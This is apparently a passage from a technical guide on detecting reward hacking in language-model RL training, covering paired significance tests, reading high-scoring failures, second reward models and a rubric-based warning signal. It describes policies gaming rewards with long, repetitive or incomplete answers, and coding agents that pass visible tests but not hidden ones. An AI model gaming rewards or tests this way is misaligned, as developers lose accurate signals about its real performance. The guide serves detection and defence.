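| Start | 50% | +0.36 | 63% | 19% |
| Midway | 65% | −0.10 | 24% | 0.3% |
| End | 25% | −0.15 | 0.8% | 0% |

By the midpoint, the difference in mean reward has turned negative while accuracy is still at its best, so tracking it warns a developer before accuracy falls. The last column gives a warning before training begins. At the start, picking the top answer out of four looks helpful because answer C is usually absent, but among 16 answers, C appears 81% of the time and is picked whenever it does. A rolling correlation between reward and correctness gives no early warning.

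Developers should compare the reward scores of right and wrong answers within each prompt, using only prompts that have both. Otherwise, a reward model that gives higher scores to answers to easy questions will appear to separate right answers from wrong ones, even if its scores don't distinguish between right and wrong answers to the same question.

Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's answers by the teacher's preference and divided them into ten equal groups. In the setting that later succeeded, higher-ranked answers were shorter and more often correct. In the setting that later collapsed, higher-ranked answers were longer, more repetitive and more often truncated. Almost none of the top group's answers were correct in that setting, but the student got hardly anything right to begin with, so length and repetition are better evidence. The teacher rarely wrote such answers itself,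 so a model that writes good answers may not be a good judge of them.

When a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) recommends plotting correctness against reward instead of time. Runs that learn at different speeds can then be compared at the same reward. If p is the share of answers that the judge accepts and q is the share of those that are wrong, the share of answers that are right and accepted is p(1 − q). It falls when

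p × (rise in q) > (1 − q) × (rise in p),

for small changes. For example, acceptance might rise from 50% to 60% while the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones rises from 10% to 30%. The share of answers that are both right and accepted then falls from 45% to 42%. A developer can estimate q by checking a random sample of accepted answers.

### Step 3: Test the drop on the same questions

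A fall in accuracy between two checkpoints could be due to chance. Verma describes a comparison in which the ranking changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500. On a 36-question test, a change in the results of just two questions can shift accuracy by almost six percentage points.

Both checkpoints should answer the same questions, because some questions are simply harder than others, and pairing removes that source of variation. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where the results differ. If b questions go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the statistic is

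(b − c)² / (b + c).

Suppose that accuracy on 500 prompts falls from 60% to 54%:

| | Later right | Later wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier right** | 240 | 60 |
| **Earlier wrong** | 30 | 170 |

The statistic is (60 − 30)²/90 = 10. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a difference at least this large in either direction would have a probability of about 0.002. The 95% interval for the fall is roughly 2 to 10 points. A test that ignored the pairing would give a probability of about 0.055, so the developer might dismiss the fall as noise.

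Kübler and colleagues prefer an exact, one-sided version, which calculates the probability of getting at least 60 heads in 90 tosses of a fair coin, about 0.001. The result also depends on the total number of changes in both directions. If 160 answers had changed from right to wrong and 130 from wrong to right, accuracy would have fallen by the same 6 points, but the statistic would be only 3.1 and the two-sided probability about 0.08.

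Their formula for the power of the test also gives the number of questions needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a real fall at the 5% level, it is about

6.2 × share of questions whose result changes / (fall in accuracy)².

If 18% of results change, as in the example, detecting a 6-point fall requires about 310 questions, a 3-point fall about 1,240, and a 1-point fall about 11,000. A test of 500 questions can therefore detect a sharp drop but is too small to detect a slow decline.

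Repeated answers to the same question are not independent, so if a policy answers 100 questions five times each, the developer has 100 independent units, not 500. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for this case, and the software library *evalci* (2026) handles it by resampling whole questions with all their answers. For several benchmarks, Kübler and colleagues find that adding up the counts works best if all the benchmarks decline, while testing the largest standardised drop works best if only one does.

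They also suggest removing questions whose results rarely change. In one benchmark, 5,604 of 12,032 questions had the same result in all ten runs of the same model. Removing such questions saves work in their setting, where developers look for small losses from compressing a model. It would be a mistake when looking for reward hacking, because a policy that stops answering also fails questions it used to get right every time.

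A significant result shows that the later checkpoint is worse on questions like these. It doesn't show that the reward caused the decline, or that a run with a different random seed would decline too.

### Step 4: Read the failures that scored well

The best place to start is with the 60 questions that the model first answered correctly and later got wrong. The developer can score both answers to each question with the training reward. If the wrong answer usually scores higher, the reward model overrates it, which is much more direct evidence than two diverging curves. If the right answer usually scores higher, the fall in performance probably has another cause.

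The reader then marks what each wrong answer lacks:

- a final result
- a required part of the task
- a verdict or choice
- support for its claims
- nothing, because the answer is complete but wrong
- nothing, because the answer is right and the grader missed it

It helps to mix some low-scoring failures in with the high-scoring ones and hide the scores from the reader. If results are missing just as often from the low-scoring failures, the reward doesn't explain the omissions. For rubrics, the exploitation rate gives a similar count for each criterion.

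The number of answers to read depends on how common the fault is. Wang and colleagues had a monitoring model read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced checkpoints to find when hacking began in their planted-flaw runs. The model marked the start of hacking at the earliest suspicious checkpoint that later ones supported. If half the answers have a fault, a sample of three will include at least one faulty answer 88% of the time. If only 5% have it, a reader needs 59 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one.

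In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) quantify this step with the newly rewarded failure rate. Among answers that earn more reward than the starting model's answer to the same prompt, this is the share that a stronger model classifies as reward hacking. Suppose 40 of 200 answers are hacks, a rate of 20%. If 80 of the 200 gained reward and 28 of those 80 are hacks, the newly rewarded failure rate is 35%, so hacks are more common among the answers that gained reward than among all answers.

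In several of their runs on questions about images, this rate was higher than the overall one. Yao and colleagues conclude that training was creating failures, not just leaving old ones in place. But their definition doesn't require the starting model's answer to have been acceptable, so some of the "new" failures may be old. Adding that requirement, as in the count of 60, would exclude them.

Their results also show that an average gain can hide declines in individual answers. With their better reward, a 32-billion-parameter model improved by an average of 0.22 points on a ten-point scale, yet 26.4% of its answers got worse.

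### A second reward model

An older method tests whether a policy has exploited the particular comparisons behind its reward model. Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against one, the train model, and used the other, the test model, only to score the results. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the test model gave lower scores than the train model. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

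Bai and colleagues caution that the two models may make the same mistakes. If annotators prefer a fluent derivation that never reaches a result, both halves of the data will contain that preference and both models will learn it. In one example, their reward models gave a much higher score to an answer with subtle errors and a claim of having searched the web than to one that admitted not knowing. The second half of the data would probably not have corrected this, since both halves came from the same kind of source.

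The method is therefore most informative when combined with an independent score. If only the train model's score rises, the policy has exploited chance features of one sample, and more comparisons should help. If both models' scores rise while the independent score falls, the models share an error that more comparisons of the same kind will not remove. Bai and colleagues consider it more rigorous to have people compare saved versions of the policy, but that is slower and more expensive.

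Raw scores from two reward models are not comparable, because training on comparisons does not fix their overall level. The same answers may average 4 from one model and 0.5 from another. Gehrmann adds that reward models reflect the policies and uses of the organisations that built them, so their scores may not measure the same thing.

One remedy is to measure each model's score from its own starting point. If the train model's average rises from 0.2 to 2.6 and the test model's from −0.5 to 1.1, the gains are 2.4 and 1.6. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer with those leads would beat the starting answer about 92% and 83% of the time. These percentages are comparable if each reward model's predicted win rates are accurate. Bai and colleagues found that their predictions became less accurate at high scores, so it is safer to count how often each model scores the new answer above the old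 one.

### Accuracy gained per unit of reward

Yao and colleagues also measure reward efficiency, which is the gain in accuracy divided by the gain in reward. When they trained a model to answer questions about charts and rewarded only the format, the reward grew 4.7-fold but accuracy grew only 1.1-fold. The efficiency was 0.172, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 for rewards that took the answer into account.

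A developer can calculate the same ratio between successive checkpoints. In the three-answer example, accuracy rises by 0.15 and the reward by 0.215 in the first half, an efficiency of 0.70. In the second half, accuracy falls by 0.40 while the reward rises by 0.08, an efficiency of −5.0. The ratio becomes unstable when the reward barely changes, so longer intervals are better late in training.

The efficiency ratio also depends on the reward's units, since multiplying every reward by ten divides the ratio by ten. The ratio works well for comparing stages of one run. Comparisons between different rewards, like the one for charts, are less reliable unless the developer first puts the rewards on a common scale.

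### The self-internalisation gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside grader during training. It compares how the policy answers a prompt alone with how it answers when it can also see the rubric. At each checkpoint:

1. Give the policy the prompt together with the rubric, and sample ten answers for each of 300 prompts.
2. Compute the log-probability of each answer per token with the rubric in view.
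3. Compute it again for the same answer with only the prompt in view.
4. Subtract the first value from the second and average over all the answers.

The formula is

gap = mean of [log p(answer | prompt) − log p(answer | prompt, rubric)] / number of tokens.

If an answer written with the rubric in view has an average log-probability per token of −0.50 without the rubric and −0.30 with it, the gap is −0.20. The gap is normally negative because seeing the rubric makes such an answer more likely. As the gap rises towards zero, the policy becomes more likely to write the same answer without seeing the rubric.

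In all four main runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the reference panel's score. With the weak judges, by contrast, the training reward was highest at or near the final checkpoint, so watching it would not have shown when to stop. The gap also correlated with the reference score at 0.91 to 0.97, but this is weaker evidence, because two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly almost whatever they measure.

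For policies of three sizes trained on medical prompts with the weak judge, stopping when the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% in reference reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when stopping at the peak of the training reward.

The gap is useful only if answers written with the rubric in view don't also get worse during training. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in both weak-judge runs, and the panel's scores for those answers stayed high. They also ruled out length as the explanation. Answers grew most under the weak judges, by factors of 4.1 in medicine and 2.4 in science, but those were the runs where the gap stopped closing.

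The gap can show when a policy has begun to exploit a judge's mistakes. Its serious limitation is that it cannot show when the rubric itself leaves out something important, because using the gap assumes that the rubric captures the whole goal. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing to the end, although judges who worked without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answer on most prompts.

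### Other causes of a fall

A fall in a held-out score while reward rises is not always reward hacking. Verma advises checking the parts of the reward and the policy's behaviour first if the reward is up and the evaluation is down, but checking the sample size, sampling settings and answer extractor if the evaluation result doesn't reproduce. The main alternatives each have a fairly cheap test:

| Possible cause | Test |
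|---|---|
| Forgetting | Score the old and new answers to the failed questions with the training reward |
| Output limit | Generate the answers again with a much higher limit |
| Answer extraction | Compare the extracted answers with the full replies |
| Software fault | Run the same checkpoint with different software |
| Noise | Evaluate the same checkpoint twice, then use the paired test |
| A benchmark that measures something else | Have experts grade a sample without seeing the benchmark's scores |

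Comparing the rewards of old and new answers on the task that got worse can help distinguish reward hacking from forgetting, in which training on one kind of task weakens performance on another. After forgetting, the new answers usually earn less reward than the old ones, whereas under reward hacking they earn more. This comparison could have helped to explain DeepSeek's fall in coding results. An otherwise identical training run without the suspect reward would be stronger evidence, but would take as much compute as the original.

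If accuracy recovers under a higher output limit, the reward may still be at fault, as it probably was in the legal run. Raising the limit would then only postpone the problem.

Extraction errors can be large. Kübler and colleagues encountered two failures unrelated to reward when they tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model scored close to zero on a set of hard mathematics problems because of a parsing mismatch, so they left that set out. A compressed version fell from 57.2% to 17.7% on the remaining tests, but spot checks with other software showed a much smaller loss, so they suspect a bug in the program that ran the model.

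Evaluation results are noisy even when the model has not changed. Kübler and colleagues reran an 8-billion-parameter model with the same settings, then with different software or hardware. Although they had turned off random sampling, between 1.3% and 2.8% of the results changed, because tiny rounding differences can alter a word and then everything after it. Overall accuracy moved by no more than about 0.14 points. They cite work on reasoning models in which such differences reached 9 points, so developers should measure the noise for the model they are testing.

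Finally, a benchmark may reward something the developer doesn't want or omit something they do want. In the strong-judge medical run, majority verdicts with and without the rubric agreed on only 27.8% of prompts. A developer with only one of those measures would have been confident about whether the policy had improved, even though the other measure would usually have given a different verdict. The right measure depends on the true objective, so the developer needs to decide what that objective is before looking at the curves.

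### When the held-out test becomes a target

Once the independent score is reliable, it can also be used to decide when to stop training. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a rule that ends a run after a set number of consecutive falls in the score and keeps the best checkpoint. In simulations, the rule wrongly stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs, but the curves were synthetic and real ones may be noisier. If a policy has levelled off and each score has independent noise, any four consecutive scores have a 1 in 24 chance of being in descending order. Stopping at that point does little harm because the rule keeps the best checkpoint.

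Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured accuracy tends to overstate how good it is, the same winner's curse as in best-of-N. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each measured accuracy has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the 20 will look about 2.8 points better than it is, on average. If the team also compares ten training recipes on the same questions, it is choosing among 200 checkpoints, and the average overstatement grows to 4.1 points.

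Adding questions to the evaluation reduces sampling error but not the grader's bias. A team that keeps whichever training recipe its held-out grader scores highest will gradually select for that grader's biases, even though no policy trains on its scores.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when coding agents work towards a visible set of tests. In its 30 programming tasks, the visible tests check each feature separately, and hidden tests combine features that the specification requires to work together. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. Nearly all the agents scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests differed widely. For the agent Codex, the gap between visible and hidden scores was largest under a search strategy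 that always kept the version with the best visible score.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole gap to reward hacking, but part of it may be a lack of ability, because combining features is harder than building them one at a time. That would fit their finding that weaker models have larger gaps. Their design is still useful for detecting incomplete work, because a program can pass every separate test and still lack the connections between features that make it usable.

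A team can protect its final comparison by keeping two held-out sets, one for logging, stopping and choosing between recipes, and another that it uses only once, after making those choices. The second set should have different questions and, where possible, a different kind of grader. If the chosen checkpoint improves on the starting model much less on the second set than on the first, the team's choices have probably overfitted the first set.
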